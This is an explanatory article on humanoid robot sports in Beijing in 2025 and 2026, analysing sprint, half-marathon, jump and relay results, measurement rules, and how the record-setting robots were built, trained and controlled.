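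The H1s could probably have gone faster. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said they had not reached their top speed of 5 metres per second in the 1,500 metres, according to 九派新闻's *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军,王兴兴回应第二名没用遥控器* (2025). An operator from Unitree's own team said its H1 had no special modifications. That robot collided with another team's operator during the race and finished third.

The main difference between the two years is that the 2026 races were for autonomous robots only. The leaders were also too fast for any operator to keep up with on foot. In 2025 many operators ran alongside their robots to steer them, and Liu saw robots knock people over. Wang said the H1 could also run without a remote control, but that Unitree had used one to go faster.

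Autonomous robots improved even more than the winning times did. The Tiangong Ultra that came second in the 1,500 metres in 2025 ran without a remote control, so the organisers multiplied its time by 0.8. Its adjusted time was still slower than the winner's 6 minutes 34.40 seconds, so its actual time must have been more than 8 minutes 13 seconds. The autonomous winner in 2026 was about three and a half times as fast.

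### The half-marathon

Beijing also holds a half-marathon for humanoid robots on roads in E-Town, a development area. At 21.1 kilometres, it tests endurance far more than any race at the Games.

| Runner | Date | Time | Average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.19 |
| Lightning, autonomous | April 2026 | 50:26 | 6.97 |
| Lightning, remote control | April 2026 | 48:19 | 7.28 |
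| Human record (Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda) | March 2026 | 57:20 | 6.13 |

Only six of the 20 teams finished the half-marathon in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). More than 100 teams entered in 2026, and about 40 percent of them used autonomous robots. The remotely controlled Lightning finished first, as Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reported, but the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. That raised its time from 48 minutes 19 seconds to almost 58 minutes, so an autonomous Lightning won with 50 minutes 26 seconds. Before the adjustment, the remotely controlled robot's time was equivalent to averaging El Guerrouj's 1,500-metre pace for 21 kilometres.

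Heat and batteries mattered much more here than on the track. 人民日报 (2026), the Chinese edition of People's Daily, reported that some robots overheated in 2026 and had to slow down, and that others fell. Teams could change batteries during the race. One Shanghai company had previously needed five or six changes of three or four minutes each, which would add 15 to 24 minutes to a half-marathon. By 2026 it had cut each change to ten seconds and lowered the temperature of the robot's main joints from 70–80°C to 60°C.

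Robots slow down if the race is long enough. Lightning won the half-marathon at a pace 30 percent slower than its 1,500-metre pace at the Games, whereas human record pace drops by only 16 percent between the two distances. The robots' lead over the human record was 45 percent at 1,500 metres but only 14 percent in the half-marathon.

Part of that difference comes from the robot and the course rather than endurance. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs in the four months between the half-marathon and the Games. The road course also had more than ten types of terrain, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), while the track at the Oval was flat. The next half-marathon, on 18 April 2027, should show more clearly how much speed the newer robots lose over a long distance.

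## The standing high jump and long jump

Tiangong Ultra also set the best marks in the standing jumps. On 25 August 2026 the Tianzhuo team won the high jump with 3.40 metres, more than three and a half times the winning height of 2025. The robot's lowest point rose higher than a basketball hoop, which is 3.05 metres above the floor. In the standing long jump, the best mark rose from 1.25 metres in 2025 to 4.83 metres in 2026.

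### The high-jump marks

Beijing Daily gives the winning height of Robotera's L7 in 2025 as 95.641 centimetres, which Global Times rounds to 0.96 metres. GMT Eight's *World Humanoid Robot Games In-Depth* (2025), which calls the maker Star Era, gives 0.95 metres for the same jump.

Five days before the 2026 Games, Unitree released a video of a new robot, nicknamed Superman, that could jump two metres from a standstill. The company had developed it in just over three months, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

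A Tiangong Ultra then jumped 2.8843 metres in the opening-night demonstration, which did not count towards a medal. 钛媒体's *超越人类最好成绩，中国机器人原地起跳2.88米*, citing state television, places the jump before the ceremony rather than during it.

China Radio International's *로봇 제자리 높이뛰기 최고성적 3.4미터 달성* (2026) names Tianzhuo as the winner of the final. Global Times' *China’s humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026) credits Team Tiangong, but the newspaper's report on the closing day also names Tianzhuo. Caixin's *图集｜会跑跳会武术 “机器人奥运会”刷新人类纪录* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultras took the first four places. 刘 had reported that Unitree would enter the event; if it did, it finished fifth at best.

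Some accounts still give the opening-night mark of 2.88 metres as the robots' best, although the 3.40-metre jump beat it later in the Games. China Daily's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), published on the afternoon of 25 August, gives only the earlier mark, and Live Science listed the same figure in September.

Most robots jumped far lower than the winner. The smallest humanoid at the Games, which is 80 centimetres tall and weighs about 13 kilograms, jumped about 19 centimetres, Global Times reported. Its short legs put it at a disadvantage because a robot can push only while its feet are on the ground. If two robots push equally hard for their weight, the one with half the pushing distance rises half as far.

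### How officials measured the jumps

Under the 2025 rulebook from the organising committee, 2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会, a robot's high jump result was the height of its lowest point above the ground at the top of the jump. The event has no bar, unlike the human high jump. The robot had to take off from both feet in a square 3 metres wide and land steadily inside it. A foot outside the square made the attempt invalid. If two robots had the same best height after their three attempts, officials compared their second-best jumps.

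The 2026 method seems to have been much the same. Cui Jie, the high-jump referee, told Global Times that officials attach a chip or tag to the lowest point of the robot's body and scan it with an instrument to find the height it reaches. They also judge the landing. A mark such as 2.8843 metres also suggests an instrument, since officials raise a bar in whole centimetres. *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (相, 2026) quotes another referee, Chen Bin, who asked, "What if robots jump beyond the measuring scale?"

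A tag on the foot could introduce a small error. When the robot folds its legs in the air, a knee or the other foot may hang lower than the tagged foot, and the tag would then give a higher result than the 2025 definition. Officials would also have to subtract the tag's height above the sole. These errors might amount to a few centimetres, but they could not explain an improvement of 2.44 metres in a year.

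### Robots and human high jumpers

Most reports compare the robots with Javier Sotomayor of Cuba, who cleared 2.45 metres in Salamanca, Spain, in 1993. The winning robot's mark is 39 percent higher than his, but Sotomayor had the large advantage of a run-up. Live Science explained that a high jumper approaches along a curve and takes off from one foot, which turns some of the forward speed into height.

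The way officials measure the jump also favours the human athlete. Sotomayor used the Fosbury flop, in which the athlete goes over the bar head first with the back facing down. When the hips are above the bar, the head and shoulders are already dropping on the far side and the lower legs still hang on the near side. Because each part of the body has to be above the bar only while it crosses, the athlete's centre of mass, the average position of the body's weight, can pass level with the bar or even slightly below it.

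A robot's whole body has to be above its recorded height at the same moment. Sotomayor's record 2.45-metre jump would have scored much lower by that measure, because his legs hung below the bar at the peak of his jump.

A robot with a mark of 3.40 metres could clear a real bar at almost that height if it moved forwards as it jumped. It would spend about 0.2 seconds within 5 centimetres of its highest point. Moving forwards at 2.5 metres per second, it would travel 50 centimetres in that time, enough to carry a folded body 50 centimetres deep over a bar at 3.35 metres.

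Human standing jumps are a closer comparison. The standing high jump was an Olympic event from 1900 to 1912, and Ray Ewry of the United States won the first title with 1.655 metres. Rune Almén of Sweden cleared 1.90 metres in 1980, the best mark usually given for the event. *视频｜远超人类，机器人跳高跳出2.8843米* (王, 2026) puts the human record at only about 1.6 metres, which is close to Ewry's jump but too low for the modern record. 钛媒体 gives a figure that is too high, listing Sotomayor's 2.45 metres as the best two-footed standing jump.

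Yicai writes that Superman's two-metre jump beat the human record by about 30 centimetres, which implies a record of about 1.7 metres. That is roughly the highest anyone has jumped onto a platform from a standing start. This is the human jump most like the robots' event, because both feet have to be above the platform at once.

| Human jump | Best height | Take-off | What has to be above that height | Robot's 3.40 metres is higher by |
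|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running high jump | 2.45 metres | One foot, with a run-up | Each part of the body as it crosses | 39 percent |
| Standing high jump | 1.90 metres | Both feet, from a standstill | Each part of the body as it crosses | 79 percent |
| Standing jump onto a platform | about 1.7 metres | Both feet, from a standstill | Both feet at once | about 100 percent |

The usual comparison with Sotomayor therefore understates the robots' lead. Even the 2.88-metre demonstration was about 70 percent higher than the best platform jumps.

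### Take-off speed and power

Once a robot has left the ground, gravity slows its centre of mass at a fixed rate, so the height of the jump depends on its speed at take-off. To rise by a height h, it needs a take-off speed of

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A rise of 2.88 metres requires 7.5 metres per second, and a rise of 3.40 metres requires 8.2.

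A robot can get the same mark with less take-off speed by pulling up its legs, because officials measure the height of its lowest point rather than its centre of mass. If folding the legs brings the feet 40 centimetres closer to the centre of mass, a robot with a mark of 3.40 metres has raised its centre of mass by 3.00 metres, which requires a take-off speed of 7.7 metres per second.

For a robot with legs as long as Superman's, which are 85 centimetres, a reasonable guess is that folding the legs raises the feet 40 centimetres relative to the centre of mass. Folding might bring the feet 50 centimetres closer to the hips. But the legs are heavy, so raising them also lowers the hips and torso slightly relative to the centre of mass, which might cancel 10 centimetres of the gain.

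These figures also give an estimate of the power. Suppose the robot weighs 75 kilograms, as Baptista reported for Tiangong Ultra, and pushes with constant force while its centre of mass rises 40 centimetres from a crouch. Its legs must do about 2,500 joules of work to raise it 3.40 metres in all, 0.40 metres during the push and 3.00 metres in the air. The push lasts about a tenth of a second, so the average power is about 24 kilowatts, or 320 watts per kilogram of body mass. Power at take-off is twice the average, and the feet push on the floor with 8.5 times the robot's weight.

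The result depends heavily on the length of the push. If the centre of mass rose 60 centimetres before take-off instead of 40, the average power would fall to about 17 kilowatts and the force to six times the robot's weight. A lighter robot would also need less power.

The table applies the first set of assumptions to each mark, although L7 is a different robot and may have folded its legs less.

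| Mark | Take-off speed without folding the legs | Take-off speed with 40 centimetres of folding | Average power per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.956 metres (2025 winner) | 4.3 metres per second | 3.3 metres per second | 39 watts |
| 2.88 metres (opening night) | 7.5 metres per second | 7.0 metres per second | 250 watts |
| 3.40 metres (2026 winner) | 8.2 metres per second | 7.7 metres per second | 320 watts |

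The power needed for a jump rises faster than its height because a higher jump takes more work in a shorter time. Going from 2.88 to 3.40 metres is an 18 percent improvement, but it would take about 30 percent more power if the robot made the same movement. X-Humanoid is unlikely to have added that much motor power in three days. The robot may have jumped below its limit on opening night, when no medal was at stake, or the team may have improved how it crouches and folds its legs.

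The robot's centre of mass probably rose about three times as far as in the best human platform jumps. A person can fold up very tightly. If that brings the feet 70 centimetres closer to the centre of mass, a jump onto a 1.70-metre platform requires a rise of only one metre. The robot's mark is twice as high, and folding its legs accounts for less of it.

Such a jump needs joints that turn very fast as well as high motor force. In a leg with a thigh and shin of 45 centimetres each, a knee bent at 120 degrees has to turn at about 320 revolutions per minute to extend the leg at 7.7 metres per second. As the leg straightens, each degree of knee movement adds less length, so the knee would have to turn faster and faster to maintain that speed. A robot therefore has to leave the ground before its knees are quite straight. Guo told 新京报 that Tiangong Ultra's joints had gained a lot of torque and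 speed since 2025, and that more powerful motors had helped with explosive take-offs.

The 2025 rules ban springs, so a robot's motors have to deliver nearly all the power for a jump during the push itself. A small motor could otherwise wind up a spring slowly and release the energy in a fraction of a second, which would let the robot jump high without powerful joints.

The 2,500 joules of work come to only about 0.7 watt-hours, so a single jump tests the battery's peak output far more than its capacity. The motors also have little time to overheat.

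### Landing

A robot that lands with its legs extended, as they were at take-off, hits the ground at about its take-off speed. If its legs then bend by 40 centimetres to absorb the impact, they have to withstand the same force as in the push, about 8.5 times the robot's weight. If they bent by only 5 centimetres, the force would be about 60 times its weight. A soft mat would reduce these forces.

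The robot also has to land in the right place. After taking off at 7.7 metres per second, it spends nearly 1.6 seconds in the air. If it starts in the middle of a 3-metre square, a sideways speed of just under 1 metre per second would carry it to the edge, so it has to take off within about 7 degrees of vertical.

Rotation is another danger. A robot that takes off rotating forwards at only 20 degrees per second would tilt by about 31 degrees before landing. It has nothing to push against in the air, so it can't simply stop the rotation. It can change its angle by swinging its arms or moving its legs, but it has to get its feet underneath it before it lands.

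In 2025, at least one robot ended its high jump flat on its back. Accounts of the 2026 final focus on the height and do not describe how the winner landed. Landing was part of the judging, so the referees presumably considered the winner's landing acceptable.

### The standing long jump

A humanoid built in Beijing won the 2025 standing long jump with 1.25 metres, according to Kaye's *Short circuit*. The best jump in 2026 was 4.83 metres, nearly four times as far. 张 (2026) credits it to Tiangong Ultra in *视频|百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录*. That article uses pictures and video from UBTech, a major shareholder in X-Humanoid, but Global Times gives the same distance.

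The best human mark usually cited is 3.73 metres, which the American football player Byron Jones jumped at a scouting event in 2015. The robot went 29 percent further. This comparison is fairer than the one with Sotomayor, because both jumps began from a standstill and were measured in a similar way.

Under the 2025 long jump rules, a robot took off from both feet behind a line, and touching the line made the attempt invalid. Officials measured from the line to the nearest part of the robot's body on landing, whether a heel, a hand or its backside, so a robot lost distance if it fell backwards but not if it fell forwards. Unlike the high jump, the long jump did not require a steady landing.

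The organisers must have changed the layout for 2026, because the 2025 landing area was only 4 metres long. The Beijing Municipal Government says they also made the take-off rules for the standing long jump more specific, but its guide to the Games does not give the new wording.

If the robot's centre of mass travelled the full 4.83 metres and landed at its take-off height, it needed a take-off speed of at least 6.9 metres per second, at an angle of 45 degrees. Leaning over the line at take-off and reaching forward with the feet on landing would lower the minimum speed, to 6.3 metres per second if together they added 80 centimetres. Both speeds are below the estimate for the high jump.

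Grip may be one reason the robot did not jump further. To take off at 6.9 metres per second and 45 degrees after a 40-centimetre push, the robot would need to push backwards with about 80 percent of its downward force, and smooth soles would slip. A lower take-off angle would need even more grip, while a steeper one would put too much of the speed into height instead of distance.

Beijing Daily reported on 25 August that some robots had jumped more than 7 metres in the long jump, compared with 1.25 metres in 2025. The next day, Global Times gave the best standing long jump as 4.83 metres, so the longer jumps were probably made in the new long jump event, in which robots seem to have had a run-up. Beijing Youth Daily describes Tiangong Ultra's jumps in that event as smooth from take-off to landing.

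A run-up would make 7 metres much easier. A robot moving forward at 10 metres per second when it left the ground would cover that distance in 0.7 seconds, and staying in the air that long takes an upward speed of only about 3.4 metres per second. But the robot would have to produce that upward speed in one brief step without tripping. Mike Powell of the United States set the human record of 8.95 metres in 1991. If the reported jumps did have a run-up, then at just over 7 metres they fell nearly 2 metres short of his record, even though the robots can run faster than any human long jumper.

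## How the record-setting robots were built and controlled

Tiangong Ultra competed at both Games, but X-Humanoid changed much of the robot in between. The company's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, described the changes in 凤凰卫视's *天工机器人百米赛是如何跑出8.86秒的？* (2026). The joints turn faster and have more torque, or turning force. The body is lighter, and its heaviest joints sit higher up. The battery can release a large current at once, and engineers upgraded the running and navigation software.

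Honor's Lightning, the closest rival on the track, is a newer design. Honor spent 11 months developing it, according to 证券时报's *11个月研发迭代、百米8.83秒打破人类纪录！拆解机器人“闪电”背后的中国智造密码*, and rebuilt parts of the robot after it won the half-marathon in April 2026.

### Published specifications

Humanoid.guide pointed out that early reports of the first record sprint gave no exact configuration, dimensions or power figures for either robot. Later accounts supplied only some of these details. For comparison, the table also includes two other fast humanoids, Bolt and Unitree's Superman. China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) reported that Zhejiang University and JingShi Technology announced Bolt in February. A dash means that the published accounts give no figure.

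| Robot | Height | Mass | Leg length | Peak joint torque | Top speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, August 2026 | 1.8 metres | 75 kilograms (disputed) | – | – | over 17 |
| Lightning, April 2026 | 1.69 metres | – | 0.95 metres | 400 newton-metres | – |
| Lightning, August 2026 | – | – | 1.05 metres | higher than in April | 14.5 |
| Superman, August 2026 | – | – | 0.85 metres | – | 12.66 |
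| Bolt, February 2026 | 1.75 metres | 75 kilograms | – | – | 10 |

The developers reported the top speeds themselves. Bolt's developers called it the fastest full-size running robot in the world, and six months later Tiangong Ultra's top speed was at least 70 percent higher than Bolt's.

Baptista gives Tiangong Ultra's mass as 75 kilograms, but 快科技's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026) lists 55. The lower figure may belong to the 2025 version. If so, the robot gained 20 kilograms in a year, even though its developers say they made it lighter. That is possible if the stronger motors added more weight than the new structure saved. The calculations below use 75 kilograms, the safer figure, because Baptista had interviewed the robot's lead engineer.

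### Stronger and faster joints

The power of an actuator, the motor unit that drives a joint, is its torque multiplied by its rotational speed. Gears can trade one for the other, so halving the gear ratio doubles a joint's top speed but halves its torque. Tiangong Ultra's joints gained both torque and speed, which new gears alone can't explain, so the motors must be more powerful. X-Humanoid has not published the size of either gain, but if each had risen by 50%, peak power would have more than doubled.

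Lightning's peak torque of 400 newton-metres could hold up a 41-kilogram weight at the end of a horizontal bar one metre long. A rough calculation shows why a sprinter needs so much. Suppose a 75-kilogram robot runs at 12 metres per second, takes six steps a second and travels one metre while each foot is on the ground. Each foot then pushes for only half of each step, so it must push with twice the robot's weight on average, and perhaps three times at the peak. If the line of that peak force passes 15 centimetres from the bent knee, the knee needs about 350 newton-metres.

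In Guangming Daily's *人形机器人跑步前进* (2026), a report on the April half-marathon, X-Humanoid motion-control engineer Ren Teng credited China's supply chain with motors that balance torque, speed and cost. Another robot in that race had blade-shaped legs with springs, which its maker said replaced heavy motors and gave it more explosive power. Accounts of Tiangong Ultra and Lightning mention no such springs, so these two robots probably rely on their motors for nearly all the force of each stride, whereas human sprinters get some of it back from their tendons.

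### Light lower legs

Running speed is step length multiplied by step rate. In its first record sprint, Tiangong Ultra averaged just under 2 metres per step and about six steps a second. To reach 17 metres per second at that step length, it would need more than eight steps a second.

Each leg has to swing forward, stop and swing back in that time, and the effort depends on where its weight is. A mass m at a distance r from the hip adds

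I = mr²

to the leg's moment of inertia, its resistance to a change in rotation. The hip torque needed to swing the leg is this inertia multiplied by the angular acceleration. Moving a part from the foot to the knee roughly halves its distance from the hip, so it adds only a quarter as much inertia.

At six steps a second, each leg completes three full swings a second. If it swings smoothly through 40 degrees on either side of vertical, one extra kilogram at the foot of a 90-centimetre leg adds about 200 newton-metres to the peak torque at the hip. The same kilogram adds about 50 newton-metres if it sits at the knee, and only 2 or 3 if it sits 10 centimetres from the hip. A real robot bends its knee as the leg comes forward, which brings the foot closer to the hip and reduces the 200 newton-metre figure, but light feet still help. The advantage grows with speed because the torque rises with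 the square of the step rate, so going from six steps a second to eight and a half doubles it.

Designers often mount the knee and ankle motors higher in the leg and drive the joints through rods or belts, which makes the leg easier to swing. X-Humanoid has not explained how it did this on Tiangong Ultra, whose legs were still heavy enough to slow its start.

A heavy lower leg also hits the ground harder. Xu Zhiyuan, who heads motion control at X-Humanoid, told Guangming Daily that lighter footfalls reduce the shock to the body and help a robot run faster, longer and more steadily. Some robots wore shoes in April partly to reduce that shock.

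Honor instead sought speed by making Lightning's legs 10 centimetres longer, which lengthens each step by about 10 percent for the same swing of the hip. But if the same mass is spread over the longer leg, the leg's moment of inertia rises by 22 percent. Honor therefore had to save weight or add torque to keep the same step rate, and 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026) reports that it did both. Honor used topology optimisation, in which software identifies material that carries little load and can be removed. It also changed the proportions of the thigh and shin, as 凤凰网科技's *荣耀人形机器人“闪电”百米测试跑出9秒32，超人类世界纪录* (2026) reported before the Games.

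X-Humanoid also redesigned parts of Tiangong Ultra's torso and waist to cut weight, AsiaOne reported, and gave the joints a wider range of movement. Tang added that the robot now runs with its body lower to reduce resistance. If Tang meant air resistance, the lower posture saves a modest amount of power. A person-sized runner needs roughly 500 watts to overcome air resistance at 12 metres per second and about 1,500 watts at 17 metres per second.

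### Missing hands and joints

Scott Walter of the investment fund RoboStrategy thinks much of the sprinters' speed came from leaving out parts. He told Live Science that the robots had no hands or wrists and fewer degrees of freedom in the shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles. A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move, and each usually needs its own motor.

Many humanoids have six degrees of freedom in each leg: three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. Removing the ankle's sideways tilt, for example, would save a motor or linkage near the foot, where weight makes the leg hardest to swing. The robot would then have to correct a sideways lean with its next step instead of by tilting its foot. A sprinter would lose little because it takes several steps a second anyway, but a robot standing at a workbench would lose much more.

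Walter, an outside observer, gave a convincing general explanation but did not specify which degrees of freedom the designers removed at each joint or distinguish between the robots. Neither X-Humanoid nor Honor has published a joint count for its sprinter.

### Battery and cooling

The battery Tang discussed also affects the robot's weight. A sprint takes a lot of power but little energy, so a battery with a high discharge rate can be smaller and lighter than an ordinary one that supplies the same current. X-Humanoid has not published the battery's capacity, voltage or maximum current.

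Lightning and Tiangong Ultra both had liquid cooling at the April half-marathon, according to *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications* by AMDT Lab, a university group in Guangzhou that works on electric motors. Tiangong Ultra's cooling water circulated outside its joints. Lightning still had liquid cooling at the Games, but X-Humanoid has not said whether Tiangong Ultra did.

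Even a litre of water would be useful as coolant in the 1,500 metres. It absorbs about 126 kilojoules as it warms by 30°C, so it could take up a kilowatt of waste heat for just over two minutes, nearly as long as the winning 1,500-metre run. In the 100 metres, the motors' metal can absorb most of the heat, so a cooling system mainly adds weight.

### Training a robot to run

Engineers at X-Humanoid trained Tiangong Ultra's running control program in simulation instead of writing out its movements step by step. 快科技 reports that they used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a reward. The centre has not released the reward, the training data or the program, so the following describes general practice.

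A computer simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy runs under a policy, usually a neural network that takes in measurements such as joint angles, body tilt and rotation and puts out a target angle for every joint. At first the copies fall over. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. A simple reward for running might be

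r = a × forward speed − b × energy used − c × body tilt

with a large penalty for a fall. The engineers choose the weights a, b and c. The algorithm maximises the total over a whole run,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count a little less. The total matters because a long step might gain speed now and cause a fall half a second later.

X-Humanoid initially designed Tiangong Omni to swing its arms like a person, but training in simulation gradually led it to raise its hands instead, Han Gang told Global Times. That fits Han's point about overheating shoulders, because folding an arm to half its length cuts its moment of inertia to about a quarter. Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, similarly told AsiaOne that Tiangong Ultra's gait seemed to suit its motors rather than copy human sprinting.

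A policy that works in simulation can still fail on a real robot, because no simulator exactly models friction, motor delays and the bending of parts. The usual remedy is to vary these properties at random during training, so that the policy has to work on slightly different robots. Too much variation tends to make the policy cautious and slow, which is a disadvantage in a sprint. X-Humanoid did not fully solve this problem. Guo told Baptista that differences between individual robots had caused problems before the final. Repairs between rounds probably made these differences worse, since a robot with a new leg no longer quite matches the one that engineers had tested.

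The team also tuned its software for each event. It worked on acceleration for the 100 metres and on speed through the bends for the 400 and 1,500, Guo told 新京报. For the high jump, Guo cited a different skill, imitating whole-body movements. Engineers typically train this skill by supplying an example of the movement and rewarding the policy for following it. X-Humanoid may have trained the jump this way, but Guo did not describe the method.

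### Keeping balance

An upright robot tips faster the further it leans, like a pencil standing on its point. When the robot's centre of mass is a metre above the ground, a small lean grows by about 70 percent in a sixth of a second, the time between two steps. The robot corrects the lean mostly by adjusting where it puts its next foot. If it is tipping to the left, it has to step further to the left.

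There is little time to do this. At 12 metres per second, a foot that stays down for one metre of travel is on the ground for 0.08 seconds. Running policies commonly update their targets about 50 times a second, which allows four updates per footfall, and only three at 17 metres per second. A faster controller in each joint works between those updates. It typically sets the torque about a thousand times a second with a rule such as

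torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second damps the movement. Neither maker has published its update rates. The newspaper commentary *荣耀机器人连破世界纪录，见证广东机器人产业新跃升* (杨, 2026) describes Lightning's whole-body balance control as working in milliseconds, which fits the usual design.

Tiangong Ultra has force sensors and a unit that measures its rotation and acceleration, according to 快科技. Yao Bin, an Honor engineer, told Guangming Daily that Lightning once ran into the lead car during a race, regained its posture and carried on.

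Honor also says that Lightning stood steadily after finishing the 100-metre final in 8.83 seconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026). Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes the robots collapsing one by one after the line. Both accounts may be right if Lightning was an exception. The report of Honor's result describes Lightning standing at the end but does not explain how it slowed down.

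### Staying in lane

In 2025, many teams had a person steer the robot by remote control. An X-Humanoid representative told People's Daily that remote control in effect lets the robot borrow a human brain to perceive the track and plan a path, and also helps with balance. An autonomous robot has to do all of this itself.

A member of Team Tiangong told Global Times that the track in the relay was only 2.1 metres wide. A robot 50 centimetres wide in the middle of such a lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so on a straight, a constant heading error of half a degree would take it out of the lane within 100 metres. The longer races also have bends, where a robot running at 10.5 metres per second around a curve with a radius of 25 metres has to turn 24 degrees every second.

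For the 100 metres, Lightning relied on cameras alone to find its lane, and Honor added a camera at the hip to stop the robot straying from it at high speed. Honor did not explain why it chose the hip, but a camera there is closer to the lines than one on the head and probably shakes less. Delay is a problem for any such system because a robot running at 12 metres per second moves 60 centimetres in the twentieth of a second it might take to process an image.

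Tiangong Ultra also has a 3D vision system, but its engineers say it can stay on course without relying on the track markings. X-Humanoid has not explained how. The robot could be comparing its surroundings with a stored map, a common method in mobile robots.

### Specialised sprinters or general robots?

Walter called the winning robots "barely humanoid" and attributed their records mainly to mechanical optimisation for a single task. "Specialization is easy, general purpose is not," he told Live Science. His employer offers investors a stake in robotics companies, so he has no obvious reason to criticise the field. Popa (2026) similarly reported, in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, that robot builders regard sprinting as the easy part of the problem.

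Some evidence from X-Humanoid supports Walter. Gao Dawei, an engineer with one of the Tiangong teams, told Xinhua that the team had accepted compromises to maximise the robot's performance. The centre also makes a general-purpose humanoid, Tiangong 3.0, which it launched in February for work in varied settings, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026). It used a third design for the robot-hand events. X-Humanoid would have less need for the other two designs if the sprinter were a good general-purpose robot.

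Tiangong Ultra won races on the straight and on the bends, as well as both standing jumps, so "a single task" is too narrow a description. These events all reward powerful, light legs but require different movements. X-Humanoid may have fitted different parts for each event, and it certainly changed the software.

The pentathlon is a better test. 张 (2026), in *视频|百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录*, reports that the Tianjiao team won it with a Tiangong Ultra, which ran, carried a heavy load, passed and grasped objects and went around obstacles autonomously in 7 minutes 38 seconds. A robot without hands or grippers could hardly have grasped objects, so this Ultra must have differed from the ones Walter described. The model is in some doubt because 新京报 had reported that X-Humanoid would enter Tiangong 3.0 in the event, and 张's pictures and video came from UBTech, a major shareholder. If it was an Ultra,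 the design can at least do other work once engineers refit it.

The makers argue that racing improves technology they can use elsewhere. Guo described running as training for going anywhere a person can go, and jumping as training for complex whole-body movements. Kang Haojie, whose company Gaoqing Power entered the smallest robot at the Games, told Global Times that such abilities could eventually help in factories, homes and rescue work.

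The best evidence that a sprinting robot's design and training methods can be useful off the track is a stair climb. Baptista reported that Tiangong Omni climbed from the first floor of X-Humanoid's headquarters to the 17th in a test this year. Stairs require a robot to place its feet precisely and lift its weight repeatedly. But the company ran the test itself, and Baptista does not say how many attempts it took or whether the robot used the same software as in its races.

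X-Humanoid's factory trial is weaker evidence because it used a different robot, Tianyi 2.0, and nothing in the account connects that robot's factory work to improvements made for racing. At Foton Cummins, an engine maker in Beijing, Tianyi 2.0 has lifted boxes of 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves, in what the factory called an early-stage exploration.

There is clearer evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from Honor's phones to its robots. Honor's engineers adapted phone battery technology for Lightning, so the robot needed fewer battery changes in the half-marathon. Wang Ai, chief strategist for Honor's robotics work, named power management, heat design and precision parts as the skills the company brought to robotics, in 南方都市报's *荣耀“闪电”连破五项世界纪录 马斯克转发关注* (2026). Honor now promises to use technology from the races in its Magic9 phones, but did not name a component or a measured improvement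 in the announcement.

Racing also tests parts only briefly. A 100-metre robot's motors have to last about nine seconds per race, with engineers waiting to repair them, while a factory robot might have to work for thousands of hours. In *Robot athletes break human records, heralding embodied AI revolution* (闫, 2026), Guo acknowledged this gap and said engineers would have to solve problems with structural fatigue, joint cooling and drivetrain durability for long-term use. X-Humanoid has not published a service life for Tiangong Ultra's joints or disclosed how many of its robots customers have put to work.

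## The relay, football and other events that need perception

A robot in the 100 metres runs in its own lane and needs to detect little more than where that lane is. In the relay it also has to deal with another moving robot, and in football, table tennis and fighting it faces a ball or an opponent whose movements aren't known in advance. Robots were much less reliable in these events than readers might expect from the sprint records.

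### The relay

Twenty-two teams entered the 4×100-metre relay in 2026, but only Team Tiangong completed a valid race in the heats. It reached the final unopposed and won in 2 minutes 20.79 seconds, according to *看机器人表演“无实物”接力赛* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻.

Global Times gives the winning time as 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, which is almost certainly a mistake. Two days earlier, the same newspaper reported the same time for the Tianjiao team's win in the 400-metre obstacle race (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). The business news outlet Yicai also gives it as the obstacle race time (胡, 2026, *捂脸跑“娇羞机器人”再夺400米障碍赛冠军*).

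Even by the correct time, Team Tiangong averaged only 2.8 metres per second in the relay, little more than a quarter of its winning speed in the individual 400 metres. Unitree won the relay in 2025, according to That's Mags' *Highlights & Laughs from the 1st World Humanoid Robot Games*, and its reported time was under two minutes. The relay is therefore one of the few events whose winning time got worse between the two Games, by at least 20 seconds.

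A harder handover does not explain this, because the robots had no baton in either year. The 2025 rules from the organising committee, 2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会, required only that any part of the incoming robot's body overlap with the next robot inside a 30-metre zone. 央视新闻 describes the same rule and zone length in 2026.

Because the relay had no baton, a team could use the handless sprinters that Scott Walter described to Live Science, even though those robots could not run a human relay.

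The main change in 2026 was that the robots had to manage the relay handover themselves. In 2025 teams could steer them remotely, so a person could watch the incoming robot, judge its speed and send the next one off.

X-Humanoid's technicians told 刘 that their robots followed the painted lines in 2025 but now work out their position on a map of the track. A map can show a robot where its lane goes, but the robot still has to detect its teammate with its own sensors or receive the teammate's position by radio. The 2025 rules let teams bring their own wireless networks, so radio was possible then, but Team Tiangong has not said which method it used.

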